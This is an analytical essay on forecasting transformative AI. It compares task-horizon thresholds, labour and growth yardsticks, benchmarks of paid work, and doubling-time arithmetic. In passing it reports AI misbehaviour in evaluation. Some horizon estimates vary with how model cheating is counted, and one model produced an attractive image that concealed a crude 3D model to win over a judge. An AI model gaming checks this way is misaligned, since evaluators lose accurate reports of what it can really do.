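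METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration does not settle this dispute, because it covers only how much AI contributes now. A self-sustaining loop depends on whether each contribution makes the next one larger or easier to achieve. A company could get 80 percent of its acceleration from AI and still have to spend more for each further gain, as Garicano and Imas expect.

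## The horizon needed to automate most paid work

If speeding up AI research doesn't keep producing further speedups, AI could take over the research at a few companies while most other work changes little. Some forecasters therefore call AI transformative only when it can do most paid work, or when it has visibly changed how fast the economy grows. They rarely specify a task length for these milestones, and tests on ordinary occupations suggest that no single length would fit.

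### Yardsticks based on labour and growth

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, from 20 percent to 100 percent. Reaching 100 percent is a very different milestone from reaching 20 percent because AI must master even the tasks that suit it least, rather than only those that suit it best.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a test near the upper end, requiring AGI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers and accountants but only an average translator would fail. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a looser test, whether AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. According to the post, Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic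 model from November 2026, "almost" passes, but the definition leaves out most actual jobs because using a computer is only part of them.

Measuring economic growth avoids having to list tasks. The world economy grows by roughly 3 percent a year, so the tenfold speedup in Cotra's 2020 definition would mean about 30 percent, enough to double output in under three years. Growth that fast would need factories, power stations and laboratories as well as office work. But the faster growth would show up in the statistics only once the change was well under way.

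In January 2026 Cotra argued on Planned Obsolescence that the term AGI had become too vague to be worth fighting over. She proposed a more concrete milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, including the chips, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The systems would have to mine quartz, manufacture chips and repair the power grid. She considers it an advantage that the milestone depends on what people have actually built. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

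Cotra later suggested on Planned Obsolescence measuring automation by how much output a sector would lose without people. So far, every sector would lose all of it. Farm machinery, for example, does an enormous amount of work but would stand idle if nobody ran it. In her terms, a sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can first produce anything on their own. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output, as it already would in chess.

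| Yardstick | Includes physical work? | Requires AI to be in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's share of cognitive tasks | No | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Very little | No |
| World growth of 30 percent a year | Yes | Yes |
| Cotra's self-sufficient AI population | Yes | Yes |
| Cotra's parity | Depends on the sector | Yes |

Cotra thinks that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. For 2026, she gave a 10 percent probability to nearly full automation of AI research and 2.5 percent to self-sufficient AI, according to a summary of her predictions on Planned Obsolescence.

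Cotra expects the two to be only a few years apart. She thinks AI that had taken over AI research could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, and that the main remaining task would be building enough robots and other equipment. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she debates this with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who believes self-sufficient AI might never happen. They discuss, among other things, the shortcomings of current robots and the tacit knowledge that industry depends on. Someone who agrees with Cotra can treat research automation as the milestone that matters, while someone who agrees with Lee has to wait for evidence from the wider economy.

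### How far horizons differ between fields

Expressing any of these yardsticks as a horizon requires knowing how horizons compare across kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from nine benchmarks. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, 50% horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only every 20 months or so.

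These estimates are rougher than METR's main series. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, so METR had to estimate how long the tasks take. Where it had only an overall score for a benchmark, it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in software. The figures also date from 2025, though METR was still citing the same gap in January 2026.

Suppose that AI reaches METR's threshold of one work-month (167 hours) in software, and that its 50% horizon in another field is 50 times shorter. It would then complete half of the jobs in that field that take a person 3 hours 20 minutes. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it typically is in software, the AI would complete 80% of the jobs that take a person 40 minutes.

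The slower field's horizon would need 5.6 more doublings to reach a month. If the horizons in both fields kept growing at the same rate, the software horizon would by then be 50 work-months, or more than four work-years. If the slower field were 100 times behind, the software horizon would be more than eight work-years by the time the slower field reached a month. If the slower field's horizon doubled only every 20 months, as self-driving's did, it would take over nine years to get from 3 hours 20 minutes to a month.

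But automating most paid work may not require a month-long horizon. A robot barista would need a horizon of only a few minutes, at a success rate close to 100 percent. In a large survey of tasks from across the US economy, described below, most took between one and ten hours. So for much paid work, greater reliability and competence in more fields would help more than longer horizons. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and its benchmarks cover hardly any of the skills they depend on.

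In some kinds of work, the time a task takes a person hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 percent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, videos would have to be more than 1,000 minutes long before the model got half the questions wrong. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't take many more steps to answer than questions about short ones.

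It is harder to explain why price failed to predict success on SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming jobs, because it seems to require skills close to those in METR's own software tasks, where task length matters a great deal. Price may be a poor proxy for hours, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. METR suggests reporting the share of the money a model earns, or its success rate, instead of a horizon measured in dollars.

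Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. But the best systems at the time succeeded on only a little over 40 percent of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do complete freelance jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with averages of 28.9 hours and $633. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. They exclude physical work, work that involves dealing with the client, and work whose results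 take a long time to appear.

For each project, an agent receives the client's brief and files. Three trained reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2 percent in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent by July. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent each, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026).

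Better testing conditions probably account for some of this rise. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the agents in the July results had up to 24 hours per project, and that a second agent criticized the work until it approved the work or the money ran out. The usual limit was $50, but Fable 5 could spend $150. If it had spent the full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, well above the freelancers' average price. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the same spending would come to about $360 per accepted project.

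The results also show that a horizon measured on software tasks can greatly overstate what a model can do in other work. METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, almost exactly the length of the median project in the index. If that horizon applied to freelance work in general, the model would have completed about half of the projects, but it completed only one in 24.

No other horizon would fit the results much better. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. In some digital art and programming, models could do in minutes what would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a video game in real time, which a skilled person can do quickly. The center therefore reports the share of projects completed instead of a time horizon.

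Human reviewers are still necessary. The center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then accepted 18.8 percent of the projects by Claude Opus 4.8, while people had accepted only 8.3 percent of them. Such a judge can also miss tricks. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

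### Office tasks

On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations, experts rated GPT-5's work at least as good as a human professional's in 39 percent of comparisons. The same model succeeded on only 1.7 percent of projects in the Remote Labor Index. The difference in project length explains only part of this gap. GDPval tasks took people just under seven hours on average, compared with 28.9 hours for projects in the index. On METR's typical curve, a 39 percent success rate at the shorter length would fall to about 15 percent at the longer one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the kind of work, since many of the index's freelance projects require video, 3D models or several files that have to match.

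Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole profession. Someone has already decided what needs doing and collected the files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

Epoch AI has tried to include that part by testing models on its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which required them to find the relevant background themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent on the scoring criteria. A few weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models,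 including two newer ones, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Epoch AI is one small research organization, and its staff chose the tasks and the standard, but few other tests measure so directly whether AI could do somebody's job.

### Success and task length across occupations

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, fitted a curve like METR's to a much wider range of work. They took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, keeping those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. They had 41 models respond to about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 tasks. People with experience of the work estimated how long each example would take and rated the responses from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

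Sixty percent of responses met that standard, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. A task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower, and in about half of the job families, including legal work and healthcare, length had no statistically significant effect. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it was four times as steep.

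On a curve this flat, the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The formula for all 41 models together gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of less than three seconds. The second figure is too far outside the data to be taken seriously, but it shows that a threshold of "one month" would mean little here without an exact success rate.

The doubling time is just as misleading. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60 percent to just over 70, a moderate gain. Yet because success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer, the task length at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most estimates for software. Even by the end of that period, the models reached 80 percent only on tasks of up to about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to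 track the success rate. They project that it will reach 88 to 97 percent on most of these tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, which they regard as a fast scenario.

They looked for errors that might have flattened their curve. METR's suite includes very short tasks that theirs lacks, but METR's curve stayed steep when they removed those tasks. Errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the difference only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer, while much ordinary work does not.

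The format of the test may also have made long tasks easier. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models could write no more than 700 words. If a report takes someone a week mainly because they have to find the figures and talk to colleagues, supplying the figures removes most of the work. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out working with files and software and repeated exchanges with other people. But the Remote Labor Index does require files and software, and success did not fall with task length there either.

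Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence against using a single horizon for paid work in general. They disagree widely about how much AI can do, but in both, the type of work and the standard for accepting it matter more than the number of hours.

### Bottlenecks

Even a high success rate on most tasks may not change the economy much. A builder who gets floor plans instantly and for free still has to wait for someone to lay the foundations. Economists call such tasks complements, because more of one is worth little without more of the other. When tasks are complements, total output depends mostly on the ones AI does worst.

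A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that everything people produce requires all tasks in fixed proportions, and that AI does a share a of the work at no cost. If the people who used to do that work sit idle, output doesn't rise at all, since nobody does any more of the remaining tasks. If they all move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by the same factor as in Kwa's uplift formula:

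1 / (1 − a)

Tasks can usually replace one another to some extent, as when a company makes up for a shortage of sales staff with more advertising. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If the elasticity is one half and all the workers whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks, automating a fraction a of tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − a)².

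| Share of work automated | Output with fixed proportions | Output with some substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

By this calculation, the lower end of Davidson's range would make the economy 25 to 56 percent larger, which is a big change but not on the scale of an industrial revolution. These gains are also one-off, so if automation stopped at 90 percent, output would jump and then return to its old growth rate. To keep output growing by 30 percent a year through automation alone, the share of work that people still do would have to shrink by 23 percent a year with fixed proportions, or by 12 percent with some substitution. Anyone who defines transformative AI by growth therefore has to forecast progress on the hardest tasks. In discussing horizons, METR likewise says that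 the date and speed of automation will probably depend on the last skills that AI acquires. It had data on few fields where AI is weak.

The model makes the generous assumptions that AI costs nothing and that a displaced programmer can become a nurse. It also leaves out land, energy and machinery, any of which could limit output before labour does. Mertens and colleagues cite work by Autor and Thompson (2025) in which automating part of a job raises or lowers its wages, depending on how much expertise the automated tasks require and how they fit into the rest of the job.

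#### Can firms work around them?

One reply is that firms don't have to automate jobs as they exist now, because they can rearrange the work so that AI rarely has to do the tasks it does badly. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks METR analysed, found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75 percent of the failures it examined. A firm could avoid that problem by connecting the agent directly to its data, so it doesn't need a mouse. This wouldn't fix everything, because agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read the text and structure behind each web page.

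Freelance work shows some signs of this kind of rearrangement. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. AI-related projects also had larger budgets and involved more hours. That fits the idea of firms reorganizing around AI, but it also means they were paying people to do more of this work. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and ambitious clients may simply be more likely to ask for AI.

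How far work can be rearranged depends on whether the difficult tasks can be avoided. Companies can often avoid using mouse clicks, for example, but hospitals need nurses. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry's adaptation by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. Her reason is that the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, so her argument doesn't apply as easily to medicine or construction.

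### Horizons and adoption since late 2025

Firms' use of AI has grown far more slowly than software horizons. In November 2025, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was just under five hours, and by May 2026 it was at least 16 hours. Between November and July, the share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent.

The second number is weak evidence about the first because they measure different things. A firm counts as a user whether it drafts an occasional letter with AI or has replaced half its staff, so the survey can miss a large increase in use among firms that already had AI. Individuals have taken up AI faster than firms. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached close to 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, but this figure also doesn't measure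 how much work AI has taken over.

Tests on paid work help separate what AI can't do from what firms haven't yet tried. In the Remote Labor Index, no manager has to approve the purchase and the AI doesn't have to work with old software, yet in July 2026 the best model failed on five out of six projects. For that kind of work, limited ability was reason enough for firms not to hand over whole projects. By November, AI could complete 41 percent of the projects, so slow adoption could explain more of why firms still don't automate any work that remains.

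Firms probably had more unused AI capability on shorter written tasks. By late 2025, the best models in the survey by Mertens and colleagues produced acceptable work on most text-based tasks. The researchers note that they gave the models all the information they needed, which can be difficult or expensive for a real firm, and that regulation and the cost of fitting AI into existing systems can also delay its use. A firm that leaves such tasks to people may be responding sensibly to these obstacles.

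A forecaster who uses Davidson's definition or the Forecasting Research Institute's can largely ignore the Census figures, because both definitions concern what AI can do. If the milestone is economic growth or self-sufficient AI, the forecast also has to include the time needed to build robots, reorganize firms and change rules, and forecasters can't infer any of that from a horizon measured on software tasks.

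## How the choice of threshold moves the date

To turn a horizon threshold into a date, a forecaster needs to know the current horizon and how fast it is growing. If the best horizon keeps doubling at regular intervals, the calculation is short:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

METR's spring 2026 estimates of Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon were at least 16 hours at 50 percent success and 3.1 hours at 80 percent. A work-month is about 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, so getting from 16 hours to a work-month takes about 3.4 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 10.4). If each doubling takes four months, AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent success after about 13.5 months, in mid-2027.

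The table applies the same rule to longer and stricter thresholds, counting from April 2026. Four months is close to most of the recent estimates of the doubling time, and seven months is roughly the average since 2019.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Wait if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month at 50% | 3.4 | 1.1 years (2027) | 2.0 years (2028) |
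| One work-month at 80% | 5.8 | 1.9 years (2028) | 3.4 years (2029) |
| One work-year at 50% | 7.0 | 2.3 years (2028) | 4.1 years (2030) |
| One work-year at 80% | 9.3 | 3.1 years (2029) | 5.4 years (2031) |
| Ten work-years at 50% | 10.3 | 3.4 years (2029) | 6.0 years (2032) |
| Ten work-years at 80% | 12.7 | 4.2 years (2030) | 7.4 years (2033) |

These dates are calculated on the assumption that the exponential trend continues unbroken. They are not forecasts, and they apply only to the kind of software tasks that METR uses.

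Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 adds 2.4 doublings, or nine to ten months at the faster pace. Requiring 99 percent adds far more, and the amount depends on the curve used to relate success rate to task length. At the faster pace, the wait for a one-month horizon at 99 percent is 3.2 years under Ord's half-life model, 3.7 years under METR's logistic curve and 4.5 years under the Weibull curve. These figures assume that 99 percent horizons grow as fast as 50 percent horizons.

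Uncertainty about the current horizon also moves the date. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating. That range spans at least 4.6 doublings, which moves every date by about a year and a half at four months per doubling.

A newer estimate fits the faster pace. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If Astra had a 50% horizon of 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026, it was almost exactly on the four-month trend, which predicts 38 hours. If horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, AI would reach one work-month at 50% in spring 2027 and ten work-years in spring 2029, a few months earlier than in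 the table. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the close match may be partly luck.

### How fast horizons double

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a one-month horizon at a 50 percent success rate and got an 80 percent interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Both dates for that threshold in the table above are earlier, partly because growth sped up. If horizons had doubled every seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest would have been about four hours in April 2026, a quarter of what METR measured.

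The size of the speedup depends on which models and tasks are included. The table shows the doubling times METR calculated in January 2026 with its original and enlarged task suites. The last two columns apply the enlarged suite's doubling times to the spring 2026 horizons.

| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged suite | Wait for one work-month at 50% | Wait for ten work-years at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
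| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.8 years | 6.8 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.2 years | 4.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 0.8 years | 3.1 years |

Changing the tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR also says Tom Cunningham pointed out that it could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025 if the estimated lengths of the longest tasks are consistently too high or too low.

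It is also unclear whether the faster pace will last. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project attributed much of it to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Companies began rapidly scaling this up in 2024, but they can't keep increasing it at the same rate once it takes up most of their training computation. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By April 2026, though, the AI Futures Project had shortened its median estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Eli Lifland.

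Growth could also speed up further. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If horizon growth sped up in proportion, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months, and ten work-years at 80 percent would be 2.1 years away instead of 4.2. But METR based this estimate on tasks that are easy to check, and thinks the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. The reported 3.6-month doubling time doesn't show a change of that size.

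### Threshold against growth rate

Kwa and colleagues argued that the growth rate matters much more than the exact horizon. They started with o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which put a horizon of one work-month about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, AI would need one more doubling, which would delay the date by 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be 4.8 years.

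Raising the threshold from one month to two would also add only 0.6 years, but forecasters' thresholds differ by much more than a factor of two. For automating coding, Nikola Jurkovic's median of 1.5 work-months and Lifland's later median of 125 work-years differ by a factor of 1,000, or ten doublings. At 218 days per doubling, that gap adds six years, longer than the delay from doubling the doubling time.

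The choice of threshold has since become more important relative to the growth rate, because slower growth delays only the doublings still to come. At a 50% success rate, only 3.4 doublings remain between 16 hours and one work-month. If the doubling time were eight months instead of four, AI would reach that threshold 1.1 years later. A threshold 1,000 times as long would add 3.3 years even with a four-month doubling time. Two forecasters who agreed on a current 80% horizon of 3.1 hours and a four-month doubling time would expect Jurkovic's threshold in 2028 and Lifland's in 2031.

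The kind of task can matter as much as its length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for unclear or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Gaps of that size are a little over five doublings. If they stayed constant and task horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag behind the benchmark by less than two years.

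However, Naam also reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Starting from 16 minutes, a one-month horizon at 80 percent success is 9.3 doublings away, which would take 3.1 years if the horizon doubles every four months and 6.2 years if it doubles every eight. The date for a threshold defined by real research tasks therefore still depends heavily on the growth rate, which a few months of data from one company can't determine.

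If Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is right, AI's 50 percent task horizon on easy-to-check software tasks will pass one work-year by the end of 2026, more than a year and a half before the date in the table.

### When each doubling gets easier

So far, every doubling has taken the same time. Suppose instead that each one takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took. If the next doubling takes a time D, then n doublings take

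waiting time = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, growth is faster than exponential. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours and assumes that the next doubling takes four months.

| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |
| One work-year | 2.1 years | 3.1 years | 4.8 years |
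| Ten work-years | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 7.8 years |
| 125 work-years | 2.7 years | 5.4 years | 12.4 years |
| Infinite | 3.3 years | Never | Never |

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, requiring a ten-year task horizon instead of a one-year one delays the date by only about four months. If each takes 10 percent longer, the delay is three years. A forecaster who expects growth to accelerate can therefore choose a very long threshold and still predict an early date, while one who assumes steady growth will get a much later date from the same threshold.

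Discussing the April 2026 update on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland changed Kokotajlo's settings in the project's model one at a time. Increasing the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder from June to October 2028. Then raising the required 80% horizon from one year to 125 years delayed it by another 14 months, to December 2029. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, that increase in the horizon would take seven doublings, or 31 months.

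Lifland listed two sources of the disagreement over length. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder can be less reliable, and that the tasks it must do are shorter. Kokotajlo also argues that AI only has to improve fast enough to keep its horizon ahead of the tasks it faces, so it doesn't need to be able to do every long task at the start. Lifland wrote that he didn't fully understand this argument, but it makes the required length depend directly on how fast the horizon grows.

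#### What a horizon means on each trend

The form of growth can also change what a given horizon means. In the interpretation Kokotajlo finds natural, a company should use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than its horizon and hire a person for much longer ones. If the horizon grew at a steady exponential rate, there would always be some length beyond which people do better. He expects AI eventually to outperform people at every length, so he thinks anyone who insists on an exponential must interpret the horizon differently.

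He acknowledged that this affects his own forecast. In December 2025, when he required three work-years at 80 percent, replacing accelerating growth with a pure exponential delayed his automated coder date by five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the exponential gave 2030. Both calculations kept the three-year requirement, but he doubted that they should, calling the requirement "kinda up in the air" once the form of growth changed. Lowering it for the exponential case would remove some of the delay, so the gap between his accelerating and exponential forecasts probably overstates how much the form of growth matters to him.

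In the project's model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor" can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to about 2050. This parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. Thomas Kwa left horizons out of his own model for METR partly because of this sensitivity.

Past data are little help in choosing the parameter. METR found that an exponential curve fit task horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date. This is evidence against strong acceleration during those years, but growth could still accelerate at longer horizons. METR also cannot estimate where horizons might level off, because it has seen no slowdown and small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

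Kokotajlo considered it plausible, though unlikely, that the speedup since 2024 was the beginning of such an acceleration. He doubted it partly because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones on which nobody expects faster-than-exponential growth. He also worried that METR would have largely stopped measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and time. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady growth from the start of growth towards an infinite horizon.

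#### A threshold in uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on horizons because it was no longer sure that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It now gives the most weight to coding uplift. In the simple version of this approach, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, which give a wait of 21 months.

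Disagreement about the required uplift matters much less here. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, would add only three and a half months. Starting from a current uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, would add almost two years. Using uplift therefore makes the forecast depend less on a guess about the threshold and more on a quantity that researchers could in principle measure now.

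### Forecasting a fixed level

A forecasting panel can avoid choosing a transformative threshold by asking when AI will reach a fixed level. One Forecasting Research Institute question uses 80% success on eight-hour tasks. Everyone then forecasts the same event, and the panel can soon find out who was right. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings from the spring 2026 horizon, so AI would reach it in about five and a half months at the faster pace and under ten months at the slower one. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and the usual fivefold ratio holds, its 80% horizon is already eight hours.

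Agreeing on the current horizon and its doubling time would not resolve most of the disagreement about the date, because it doesn't show which horizon requirement is right. From eight hours, Jurkovic's requirement for coding is five doublings away and Lifland's is fifteen. If each doubling takes four months, Jurkovic would expect to wait 20 months and Lifland five years.

The answer would also be very weak evidence of whether growth is accelerating. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, AI gets from 3.1 to eight hours only about three days sooner than on a steady trend. METR's choice of curve can change the 80% horizon by up to a factor of two, which shifts the date by up to four months. A question about one work-year would distinguish the two growth assumptions better, because their dates are a year apart, but someone would have to build and time tasks of that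 length to settle the question.
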